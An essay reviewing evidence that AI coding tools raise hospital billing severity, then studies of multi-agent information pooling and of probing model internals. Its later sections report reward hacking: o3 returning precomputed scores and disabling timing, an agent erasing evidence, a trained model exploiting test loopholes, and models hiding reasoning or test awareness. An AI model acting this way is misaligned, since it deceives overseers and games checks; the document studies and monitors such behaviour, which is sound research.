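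Recorded severity is a proxy for how sick patients are and how much care they need, and it had problems before hospitals used generative AI. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, cite a study that found hospitals recorded more major complications between 2012 and 2016, and earned more for them, without a matching rise in disease severity. Federal inspectors found a similar trend from 2014 to 2019 in Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026) compares hospital stays by the same people before and after they turned 65, and finds that coding was more intense once they had Medicare. This fits the suspicion that recorded severity depends partly on who is paying, although people also get sicker with age.

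### One admission, from bedside to insurer

Suppose a woman loses a fair amount of blood while giving birth. An ambient scribe, software that drafts the medical note from the doctor's conversation with the patient, records that she feels dizzy. A blood test shows low hemoglobin. A rushed doctor might have left both out of the notes. Coding software then scans the note and lab results and proposes a secondary diagnosis of acute posthemorrhagic anemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. If the diagnosis goes on the claim, the birth moves up a payment tier. If the two tiers paid $10,000 and $12,000, to use invented prices, the hospital would earn $2,000 more, whether the woman received a blood transfusion or just another blood test.

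The insurer may use AI to review the claim. Luke Chalker of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers that together cover more than 100 million people, told CNBC that its member companies do this, but that a clinician always reviews a clinical denial (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Some insurers also lower the payment level of claims for doctors' visits, which have their own scale. According to Digital Health Insights, Cigna began in October 2025 to lower many mid- and high-level claims by one level automatically unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one.

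A hospital's coding tool looks for diagnoses that a single patient's chart supports, and an insurer's tool looks for claims to challenge. Neither has to measure whether patients in general are getting sicker. Companies that sell coding tools advertise how much money the tools bring in. Wennberg and colleagues list some of these advertisements, including one that promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent and another that reports $11.3 million a year in new revenue for one hospital system.

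### What the insurers found

On 24 September 2026, the association published an analysis of anonymized claims for hospital admissions. It estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million, or roughly $9 per insured person, to its members' costs in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reported that $653 million of the increase came from secondary conditions. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. Hospitals also diagnosed more anemia in these patients but did not give more transfusions.

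The association argued that patients who were truly sicker would have received more treatment. It also noted that a single lab value can support some of these diagnoses, which makes them easy for software to find. More than 60 percent of hospital systems had begun using AI coding tools as the trend developed.

Wennberg and colleagues published an earlier study for the association in March, and their brief explains the method in more detail. They used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 from insurers with about 62 million members. They calculated what admissions in 2024–2025 would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level, and treated the difference as the cost of more intense coding. Suppose a complex admission costs $20,000 and a simple one $12,000. If the complex share of 1,000 admissions rises from 50 to 55 percent, the total rises from $16 million to $16.4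 million, and the extra $400,000 is counted as the cost of more intense coding. The result would be the same if 50 more patients really had been seriously ill, so the researchers needed other evidence to rule that out.

The study estimated that coding accounted for about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024. HFMA (2026), a trade association for hospital finance staff, reported the study's totals as $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care over three years. These figures cover some of the same period as the September estimate, so they can't be added to it.

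The researchers looked for evidence about treatment in maternity care. They compared hospitals where the share of maternity patients diagnosed with anemia had grown by more than 30 percent with all the other hospitals.

| Share of maternity admissions | Fast-growing hospitals, spring 2022 | Fast-growing hospitals, early 2025 | Other hospitals, spring 2022 | Other hospitals, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
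| Anemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the fast-growing hospitals, anemia diagnoses tripled, rising by 8.3 percentage points, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 points. The brief describes transfusions there as flat, although they rose by half from a very low level. One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system where anemia diagnoses had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for anemia.

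The evidence linking AI to more intense coding is weaker than the evidence linking coding to cost. The March brief bases its inference about AI on the timing of the increase, its concentration in some hospitals, and press releases about new software. It does not compare hospitals that had the tools with hospitals that did not. Chalker told CNBC that AI appears to be one of several factors contributing to more intense coding.

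### Evidence from outside the insurance industry

The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology, has changed its view of ambient scribes as hospitals have adopted them. In March 2025, its *Expert taskforce explores potential for AI-enabled technologies* called their financial impact unclear. In January 2026, the institute brought together leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Axios reported that both the insurers and the hospitals agreed that coding had become more intense. By October, the institute had concluded that scribes and billing tools were raising costs (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*). One health system took in $1,004 more per provider each month.

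That comes to about $12,000 a year, close to the $13,000 per clinician that one vendor advertises. Advisory Board (2026) reports that a study at the University of California, San Francisco found an effect of only about $3,000 a year for each physician who used a scribe. None of these amounts measures coding alone, because doctors who spend less time on notes may see more patients.

HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* summarizes a study by the data company Trilliant Health of outpatient visits at six health systems that adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed as highly complex rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. Trilliant described the causes as "not clearly understood". The official guidelines for coding such visits also changed, which could explain part of the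 rise.

Most of this evidence is about scribes and doctors' visits, but the $942 million figure is about hospital admissions. Holmgren, a researcher, said in a Healthcare Brew article that it was not yet clear whether scribes would have a real effect on inpatient revenue. The best evidence on inpatient bills therefore comes from insurers, who would save money if hospitals coded less.

### The case that the records improved

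The American Hospital Association told CNBC that the September analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending. The association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month earlier, argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is aging, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It attributes 19 percent of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker and more complex patients. It also says that AI makes coding more precise, that people still validate the results, and that hospitals remain legally responsible for them.

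The fact sheet's evidence includes a rise of about 5 percent in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. The index is the average payment weight of a hospital's DRGs, so more intense coding raises it even if patients are no sicker. It can't show whether recorded severity still matches how ill patients are, because it is calculated from recorded severity. An aging population and the move to outpatient care also do little to explain why anemia rose suddenly among new mothers at some hospitals and not others.

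Earlier under-recording explains that pattern better. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that not every hospital's documentation team reviews maternity charts, and that those that do often record this kind of anemia. A hospital that started checking these charts, with or without AI, could report a jump in anemia while its patients stayed the same. The insurers' figures partly support this. The fast-growing hospitals began at about half the rate of the others, so nearly half of their increase only brought them level. Because the researchers selected these hospitals for their growth, they were likely to pick ones that had started unusually low. But the hospitals' rates then rose well above the others', which needs a further explanation unless the others were still recording too little.

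Transfusion rates can't distinguish inflated records from more complete ones. If hospitals used to leave mild anemia out of the record, the women who badly needed blood would mostly have received it anyway, and recording the mild cases would not increase transfusions. Flat transfusion rates are good evidence that patients did not become sicker, but they are also what we would expect if the records improved. Gale reports that hospitals make a related point, that a patient can have the diagnosis without needing a transfusion. The insurer's audit is better evidence of inflation because the insurer checked the diagnoses themselves, but the audit covered one extreme case and was not independent.

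Better records can also make the payment system less accurate. Suppose a tier's price is based on the cost of treating anemia from a time when coders recorded mainly serious cases. If software then adds many mild cases, the price will be too high for the tier's average patient, even if every diagnosis is correct. Recorded severity would then be a worse guide to how much care patients need, although it would show more accurately who is ill. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate, while others make no difference to care but still raise the payment.

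In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), companies that make billing tools accept that payments have risen but blame the billing system, and say their tools can correct years of under-documentation. This is a fair point, since a system that pays more for each additional diagnosis will cost more when software finds diagnoses that people used to miss. Insurers also respond to such incentives. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers receive more public money if their members appear sicker. The hospital association cites a 2025 estimate by a federal advisory body that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

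Razia Hashmi, another executive at the insurers' association, conceded that correct coding may explain some of the differences between similar hospitals. She considered upcoding with the help of technology more likely, according to *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026). Recorded severity fairly clearly rose faster than treatment at some hospitals, but the evidence does not show how many of the new diagnoses were false or how much of the increase would have happened without AI.

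### Who held the evidence and who spoke

A tool that reads one chart holds very little evidence of a change in coding. The childbirth figures show how little, if we assume that every patient who received a transfusion also received the anemia diagnosis. At the fast-growing hospitals, 80 percent of patients with the diagnosis had no transfusion in 2022. By 2025 the figure was 90 percent. Suppose someone thinks a hospital is equally likely to be following the 2022 pattern or the 2025 pattern, then reads the chart of one patient with anemia and no transfusion. The probability of the 2025 pattern rises only to

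0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 0.53.

If the reader instead sees 100 such diagnoses, 90 of them without a transfusion, the odds in favor of the 2025 pattern are about 39 to 1. Unlike a single bit in the parity example, each chart provides a little evidence, and the evidence adds up. But even a thousand charts would show only that the pattern had changed, because inflated records and corrected ones can both produce the same change.

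Hospitals had the best evidence for distinguishing between these explanations because they had the lab results, the treatments and the software's installation date. A hospital could have run its new tool on charts from before the installation and asked independent doctors to check the results. If the tool had found just as much anemia in the old charts, and the doctors had agreed, the hospital would have known that it had been under-recording the condition. Vendors could have made the same comparison across their customers, with permission. Insurers could see claims from many hospitals, but generally not the full charts or which software had suggested a diagnosis.

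People in several of these organizations concluded that coding had become more intense. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and hospitals had all said to her "in private" that scribes were clearly responsible. They may not have concluded that the records had become misleading, since the hospitals could regard the increase as overdue accuracy. Nobody has shown whether any of the AI systems involved represented a gap between the records and reality. The coding tools could assign codes without checking whether the records were misleading, even if they ran on models capable of doing so.

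People with power heard fairly quickly the claim that something had gone wrong. Insurers were complaining about AI coding on earnings calls before the March study appeared. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) describes a PwC survey in which nearly 70 percent of health plans named AI documentation and coding tools among the three main trends that would push up costs the following year. In September, Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency responsible for Medicare, warned that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing, according to *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026). He thought the short-term cost was worth paying for later savings.

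In much of the response so far, insurers and hospitals have acted separately. Insurers cut payments or tighten reviews, and hospitals appeal. Whaley called this an "administrative arms race" and said the expensive tools on both sides have nothing to do with providing appropriate care. A payment cut might bring spending back down without making the records more accurate.

### General knowledge and knowledge of the instance

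A model can have general knowledge about such cases, meaning knowledge of a tendency, for example that AI coding tools tend to raise recorded severity when hospitals earn more for sicker patients. It can also have instance knowledge, which covers where and how much this is happening, for example that one hospital's anemia diagnoses have risen by eight points while its patients' health has stayed the same.

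Published findings provide general knowledge about upcoding. A language model trained on news from 2026 can give a hospital director an account of the incentive, the $942 million and the risk without having processed a single patient chart. But the same account could apply to any hospital with the software, including one that had only corrected past omissions in its coding. Finding the concept of upcoding in a model's internals while it processed a hospital's chart would therefore not show that the hospital was upcoding.

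To tell whether a particular hospital's codes have stopped tracking its patients' health, someone has to collect many records from before and after the AI tools arrived, match the diagnoses to treatments or lab results, and compare the hospital with similar ones. Much of the insurers' analysis consisted of counting and comparing, which a capable model with the same claims data could do. The obstacle for a model working inside one hospital or insurer is access to the data, and perhaps that nobody has asked it to look.

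General knowledge still helps a model decide what to look for. An AI agent in a hospital's finance office might notice that anemia diagnoses had tripled soon after the hospital installed new software. It would have good reason to request an audit if it knew the general tendency, even without data from other hospitals. But the same knowledge could lead it to accuse a hospital of inflating its records when the software had only found anemia that doctors used to leave out.

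It is much easier to argue that a capable model would recognize how billing measures fail in general than that it would detect a failure at a particular hospital. An insurer's model and a hospital's model could give the same account of all the published research on AI coding and still reach different conclusions about that hospital, because the insurer's model had data on competing hospitals' claims and the hospital's model had the patients' blood tests.

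## Experiments in which each AI agent holds one piece of the answer

In the billing case, an insurer's model and a hospital's model would have different parts of the evidence. Researchers have tested whether AI agents in that position reach the right answer when they can talk to each other. Many of these experiments use a design called the hidden profile, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 to study human groups. Every member receives the same shared facts, which make a wrong option look best. Each member also receives information that nobody else has, and pooling this private information shows which option is right. The group therefore starts with distributed knowledge of the answer, although no member knows it.

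Human groups do badly at tasks in which each member holds only part of the answer. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis which found that such groups talked much more about shared facts than about private ones, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

### The evacuation task

Li and colleagues adapted the design for language models in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one of its tasks, four agents must decide whether to evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four receive the same seven facts. Three describe the routes: a bridge over the river to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. Another three describe the shelter. West City has hotels stocked with supplies, East Town has accommodation and volunteers, and North Hill has a school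 with little privacy. The seventh is that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill, which makes North Hill look like the worst choice.

Each agent also has one private fact. The first agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts mean the bridge to West City will flood. The third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. By combining these facts, they can work out that nobody can get through the tunnel to East Town. North Hill is the right answer because cars can still use the driveway.

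Sharing half of the private facts isn't enough. If only the first two agents share theirs, the group can rule out West City, but East Town still looks better than North Hill. Unlike a bit in the parity example, a private fact here can be suggestive by itself, since a river just below a bridge is a reason to worry about the bridge. But it gives the agent that has it no reason to prefer North Hill.

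The agents take turns speaking, one or two sentences at a time, and then each one votes. Nobody tells them that their facts differ.

### How the groups did

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three by hand, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of the 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80 percent of the time when given every fact and at most 20 percent of the time when given only the shared facts and their own private fact. They did not select tasks based on whether groups failed after discussion, so the selection did not predetermine the main result.

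Across 15 models, agents voted correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts answered correctly 80.7 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67 percent in groups and 98 percent alone with all the facts. Discussion made almost no difference to groups of GPT-5-Nano agents. Models that did better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

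Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| Correct votes on three tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54 percent of the gap between the first and last columns for people, but only about 31 percent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was better than people at interpreting a complete set of facts but worse at assembling one through conversation.

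Longer discussion did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 11 percent after five rounds to 23 percent after fifteen, then fell to 13 percent after twenty, though the fall could be due to chance. Larger groups mostly gained less from discussion. Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four, 6 in groups of five, 20 in groups of six and less than 1 in groups of seven. There were only five tasks for each group size above four, so the exact pattern means little.

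In other experiments, performance doesn't decline steadily as groups grow. In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), each agent sees a small piece of a flag and the group tries to name the country. Groups of GPT-4o agents that talked in pairs did best with 16 members. Smaller groups more often agreed on a wrong country, and larger ones more often split between the right country and one whose flag shared some of the same features.

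### The questions nobody asked

To find the weak point, Li and colleagues made every agent use the first round to state everything it knew. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4 to 93 percent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17 to 98 percent, so the agents could interpret the facts once they had them. In ordinary discussion, weaker groups quickly agreed on the option favored by the facts everyone already had, without asking what else anyone knew. Agents in the best groups said when something was new to them, with remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me", and asked for more.

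The groups did poorly partly because the agents weren't warned that their information differed. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that it did, accuracy rose from 23 to 37 percent, and an instruction to share everything raised it to 47 percent. This was still well below the 73 percent that single agents reached with all the facts.

Adding an agent that summarized each round raised accuracy to 71 percent for groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents, but to only 24 percent for groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A summary can't include a fact that no agent has mentioned. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) found that a final decision-maker did worse with the complete transcript of a natural discussion than with no notes, because the agents had never shared the useful evidence.

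In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) show why asking first can matter. One agent has a table of 64 yes-or-no service decisions, and another knows which entry the group needs. If the agent with the table has to speak first, it must send all 64 bits to be sure of including the right one. If the other agent asks first, it can identify the entry in six bits and get the answer in one more. With tight limits on message length, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases correctly when one agent asked first, but only 74 when the other sent as much of the table as it could. Writing the table more compactly removed the difference. Asking therefore matters most when an agent has far more information than it can pass on, as a hospital's model with millions of records would.

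The result also depends on what the agents report. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent knows what a customer ordered and another knows a product's specifications. When the agents reported only their probabilities that the product matched the order, the combined estimate was right in 44 of 60 cases. When they passed on the underlying facts, a final model was right in all 60. Reporting only probabilities lost the same kind of information that two systems in the parity example would lose if they told each other only "one half".

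*Silo-Bench* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents found suitable ways to communicate without instructions but failed to turn what they exchanged into correct answers, and that performance collapsed as tasks became more complex and groups grew. The facts in HiddenBench are few and easy to combine, which may be why just sharing them was almost enough.

### Protocols that bring the facts out

Li and colleagues tested a simple protocol that does not tell the agents that their information differs. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4 to 80 percent for GPT-4.1, from 17 to 73 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4 to 74 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

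Each agent in the evacuation task has eight facts and would share at most four of them under this protocol. If every agent picked four at random, all four private facts would be shared one time in sixteen. The agents evidently chose much better than that, perhaps because looking for an objection to the leading option led them to their private facts. An agent in a real institution might have to choose from thousands of facts.

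Disagreement for its own sake is less dependable. When Li and colleagues instructed one GPT-4.1 agent in each group of four to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23 to 49 percent. The same change cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 89 to 31 percent.

Babu and colleagues go further and put a controller in charge of the conversation. Before each turn, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. From these reports and the transcript, the system estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, and whether the last message added new evidence. In the simplest version, fixed rules then determine the next step:

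- If the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, the agent that disagrees most has to challenge the leading answer.
- If the members disagree strongly, that agent explains its reasons.
- If the discussion is repeating itself, the agent that has spoken least has to offer a new fact.
- Otherwise, the agent that has spoken least has to share its most useful facts.

The controller can follow these rules without reading the private facts or solving the task. The rules raised average accuracy across 12 models on HiddenBench from 26 percent, when agents took turns, to 83 percent. For 11 of the models, agents using the best version of the controller did at least as well as agents that were given all the facts and had no discussion. The method takes a lot of computation because the system tries out several next steps before it commits to one. It also needs someone with the authority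 to decide who speaks, and rival companies or agencies may not have such a person.

### Models released in 2026

Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. Babu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 95 percent of the HiddenBench tasks with full information and 43 percent after ordinary discussion. With the rule-based controller, it solved all of them.

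In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench on nine models, including GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini-3.8-flash, and found large gains from discussion. But they told each agent that everyone held a private fact and asked it in every round whether it wanted to share its own. These prompts removed much of the original version's difficulty.

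In the researchers' own, harder task, five agents choose between two job candidates by counting the findings in each one's favor. A shared briefing contains one finding for the stronger candidate and three for the weaker. In the hardest version, each agent also has two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. It therefore counts three for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker, and prefers the weaker one. If the agents pooled all their findings, they would count eleven for the stronger candidate and eight for the weaker, and choose correctly.

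Suppose instead that each agent shares only the finding that supports its current choice. The public evidence is then one finding against eight. Even after adding its own two unshared findings, each agent counts three against eight and is more confident in the wrong answer than it was at the start, although every statement in the discussion was true. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tended to share selectively in this way. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

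Agents can also hide their disagreement. In a mathematical model of such groups, Mansuri and colleagues write c for the chance that an agent publicly goes along with a majority it privately disagrees with, and a for the chance that it then adopts the majority's view. They write γ for the net rate at which visible disagreement moves agents to the right answer. A small minority with the right answer grows only if

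(1 − c) × γ > c × a, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a).

When a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the minority grows if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time. The model leaves out new facts from the discussion, and it underestimates how often real groups recover.

To test the role of hidden disagreement, the researchers privately asked each agent for its answer, then published that answer in place of its public one. This helped groups of GPT-4o-mini agents but made little difference to the other three models, whose public and private answers already matched. When groups of those models failed, it was mostly because the agents hadn't reached the right answer, not because they were concealing it. However, a private answer is still an output and may not match what the model represents internally.

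*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used a more realistic setting, a simulated clinic with a full calendar. Agents have to book urgent patients before a deadline and find new appointments for the patients they displace. The paper compares a single coordinator that handles every call with a team in which each caller has a separate agent. Agents in the team can message each other and read shared notes. The facts that show a case is urgent arrive either in a single call or spread over two to five calls.

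| Successful bookings | Team, scattered facts | Coordinator, scattered facts | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.9% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.8% | 59.6% | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 84.6% | 71.1% | 83.3% |

GPT-5.6-sol comes closest to the pattern in HiddenBench. Scattering the facts lowered its teams' success rate by 36 percentage points and its coordinator's by only 4. Claude Opus 5's teams, however, did about equally badly whether or not the facts were scattered. Collecting the evidence in one place would not have been enough for them, because in 80 percent of the scattered cases they missed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructing them to insist on a same-day visit, act on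 information from other callers, and book before ending the call raised the teams' overall success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent.

### Choosing an answer and noticing a problem

These experiments suggest that a group of capable AI advisers may not recognize a failed measure when each has only part of the evidence, even if any one of them would recognize it when given all the evidence. Before the four evacuation agents communicated, an inspector would also have had to combine readings from all four to find the answer.

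But the researchers split the facts so that no agent could succeed alone. In real institutions, evidence overlaps, and one member often has enough to reach the answer alone, as some mortgage auditors did. HiddenBench also did not tell its agents that their information differed, whereas an institution could tell its agents and adopt a protocol with modest effort.

In other ways the agents' task in these experiments is easier than noticing drift. The agents know that there is a question, they have a list of possible answers, and together they hold all the facts they need. An agent that manages a hospital's billing has no such list, and perhaps nobody has asked it whether the records still match the patients.

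Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to this problem in *Right Answers, Wrong States* by testing what a group gets wrong outside the question it was asked. In tasks about healthcare and disaster response, they compared the group's combined account of the situation with the full facts. When they divided entirely reliable facts among several agents, the quality of this account fell by about 34 percent, but accuracy on the question fell by only 7 to 12 percent. The groups could often answer the question without the parts they had lost.

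Wan and colleagues then added false information and tested how it affected a later task that drew on more of the account. When models wrote broader treatment plans from accounts that still contained errors, 43 percent of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on the correct facts. Anyone who judged the groups by their answers to the original question would have missed most of those errors.

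## What a single model's internals contain

Votes and messages show only what AI agents report. An agent that goes along with its group's wrong answer, or keeps quiet about a misleading measure, might still represent the truth internally. Researchers look for such representations in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers need examples whose answers they already know. Suppose they give a model 500 reports on schools whose test scores match their pupils' reading ability and 500 on schools whose scores don't. They record the model's activations at one layer for every report, average each group, and subtract the matched average from the mismatched one to get a direction. The probe scores a new report by how far its activations lie along that direction. If each activation had only two numbers, and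 the mismatched reports averaged (3, 1) while the matched ones averaged (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). The probe would use only the first number and flag any report where it was above 2, the midpoint between the two averages.

The researchers then test the probe on new reports. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. As a check, researchers can shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which should bring the AUROC down to chance.

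A probe may find nothing even when the model contains the information, because the probe's designers chose the wrong layer or the wrong way of summarizing a long text. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes that averaged over a whole response, or read only its last token, were very sensitive to length and became easy to evade as the model's responses grew longer during training. A design that gave more weight to the informative parts of a response avoided this problem.

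The information may also be in a form that a simple probe can't read. Suppose one model receives both bits from the parity example and its activations are just (x, y). There is a gap at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but not at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between their averages is zero and the probe finds nothing. A more complex classifier could separate the cases, but only by comparing the bits itself. A researcher who used one might wrongly conclude that the model represented the gap, when its activations contained only the evidence for it.

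A successful probe can also mislead. It may detect something that merely accompanies the gap, such as the tone of reports about bad schools, or it may detect information that the model never uses. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models read sequences produced by random movement through a hidden arrangement of states, such as a line. They formed internal representations of the arrangement but could not use them flexibly in a new task. GPT-5 and other reasoning models did not fully solve the task either, though many did much better. To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers can remove or strengthen the corresponding direction in the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

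### Models that exploit a score and admit it

Some of the clearest evidence that one model can represent a gap between a measure and reality comes from models that cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task meant to score OpenAI's o3 on writing a fast, correct program for a graphics chip. Instead of writing one, o3 earned its score with code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated. The code also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure running time.

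METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR contrasts o3 with an older AI that exploited the scoring of the video game CoastRunners. That system could not have known it was cheating, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented. But knowing did little to restrain o3. On one task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect, and o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

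A model might compare its plan with the user's wishes only because someone asked it to, so these answers are limited evidence about what o3 represented while it was cheating. The comments in its code are better evidence. In them, o3 wrote that it would return the precomputed answer if it could find it and do the real calculation otherwise. OpenAI also ran METR's detector on o3's private reasoning from past tasks, and in the samples METR reviewed, the reasoning closely matched what o3 had written in its output. But o3 could be wrong about the scoring. On one programming task, it often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available.

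Newer models still do this. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, a later METR study found that an Anthropic agent exploited loopholes after a programmer told it not to cheat or use workarounds. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase evidence of how it reached its result. Erasing evidence suggests the model represented both what the user wanted and what the user would see, although a habit learned in training could produce the same behavior.

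### What probes find in models that cheat

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a model's internals while it learned to cheat. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed. The tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. In one, a program could return an object that counted as equal to anything the tests compared it with. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86 percent, while the pass rate on a complete set of tests, not used for training, peaked at 49 percent and then fell to 12 percent. By the end, about 65 percent of the model's solutions were cheats, which passed the incomplete tests and almost entirely failed the complete ones.

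Throughout training, the researchers showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one worked, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without working. They recorded the activations just before the model answered. Probes for the three questions predicted the model's answers with AUROCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85. The model therefore represented whether a program worked separately from whether the tests would accept it, which is necessary for representing a gap between the two. The three signals appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96 of training, before cheating became frequent at about step 164.

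A system can exploit a gap between a measure and the task before it represents that gap. Early in training, the model usually misclassified cheats as real solutions. At step 40, its reasoning described 82 percent of a fixed set of cheats as correct. In one example, it submitted the equality trick and argued that this solved the problem. By step 200, its reasoning described 14 percent of the set as correct and 74 percent as failing the task.

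A model can also represent a gap between a measure and reality without exploiting it. When Beigi and colleagues began rewarding their model for passing the complete tests, its cheating rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps, but it could still explain the cheats about as well as before when asked. After 80 steps the researchers brought back the flawed tests, and frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model's written reasoning also left out about a third of the loopholes it could identify when asked directly.

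The activations came from prompts asking about the gap, so the probes may show only what the model infers when asked. Another test suggests that the model also uses this information without being asked. Removing all three directions lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61 to 59 percent. However, the removal also suppressed partly correct honest solutions and increased ordinary failures, so the directions may carry information about the tests in general.

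Other detectors give less specific evidence. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models, one on examples of cheating and the other on ordinary instructions. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two versions by their activations. On new versions trained on a mixture of both kinds of data, the classifiers mostly agreed with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. Their F1 scores, which reach 1 only if a detector catches every cheat and raises no false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. But a classifier trained this way may detect a habit of cheating rather than a conclusion by the model that the score is misleading.

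*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) has a similar limitation. It found that simple probes like those described above easily detected cheating. Adjusting the activations whenever a probe's reading passed a threshold reduced cheating, even in tasks without code, although the directions came from coding tasks.

Developers use such readings in practice. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that searched training samples for internal features linked to cheating, deception and distress. akulakov writes in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* that a representation of "desperation" rose before the model started to cheat and dropped after it succeeded. A monitor could use this signal to predict cheating, but not to tell whether the model had concluded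 that the score was misleading.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a method that turns a model's activations into readable text, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. The text suggested that two Claude models sometimes believed they were being tested without saying so. But Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, warns that these descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer researchers read. Researchers would need independent evidence to confirm a description that mentioned a failed measure.

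### Facts that no single document states

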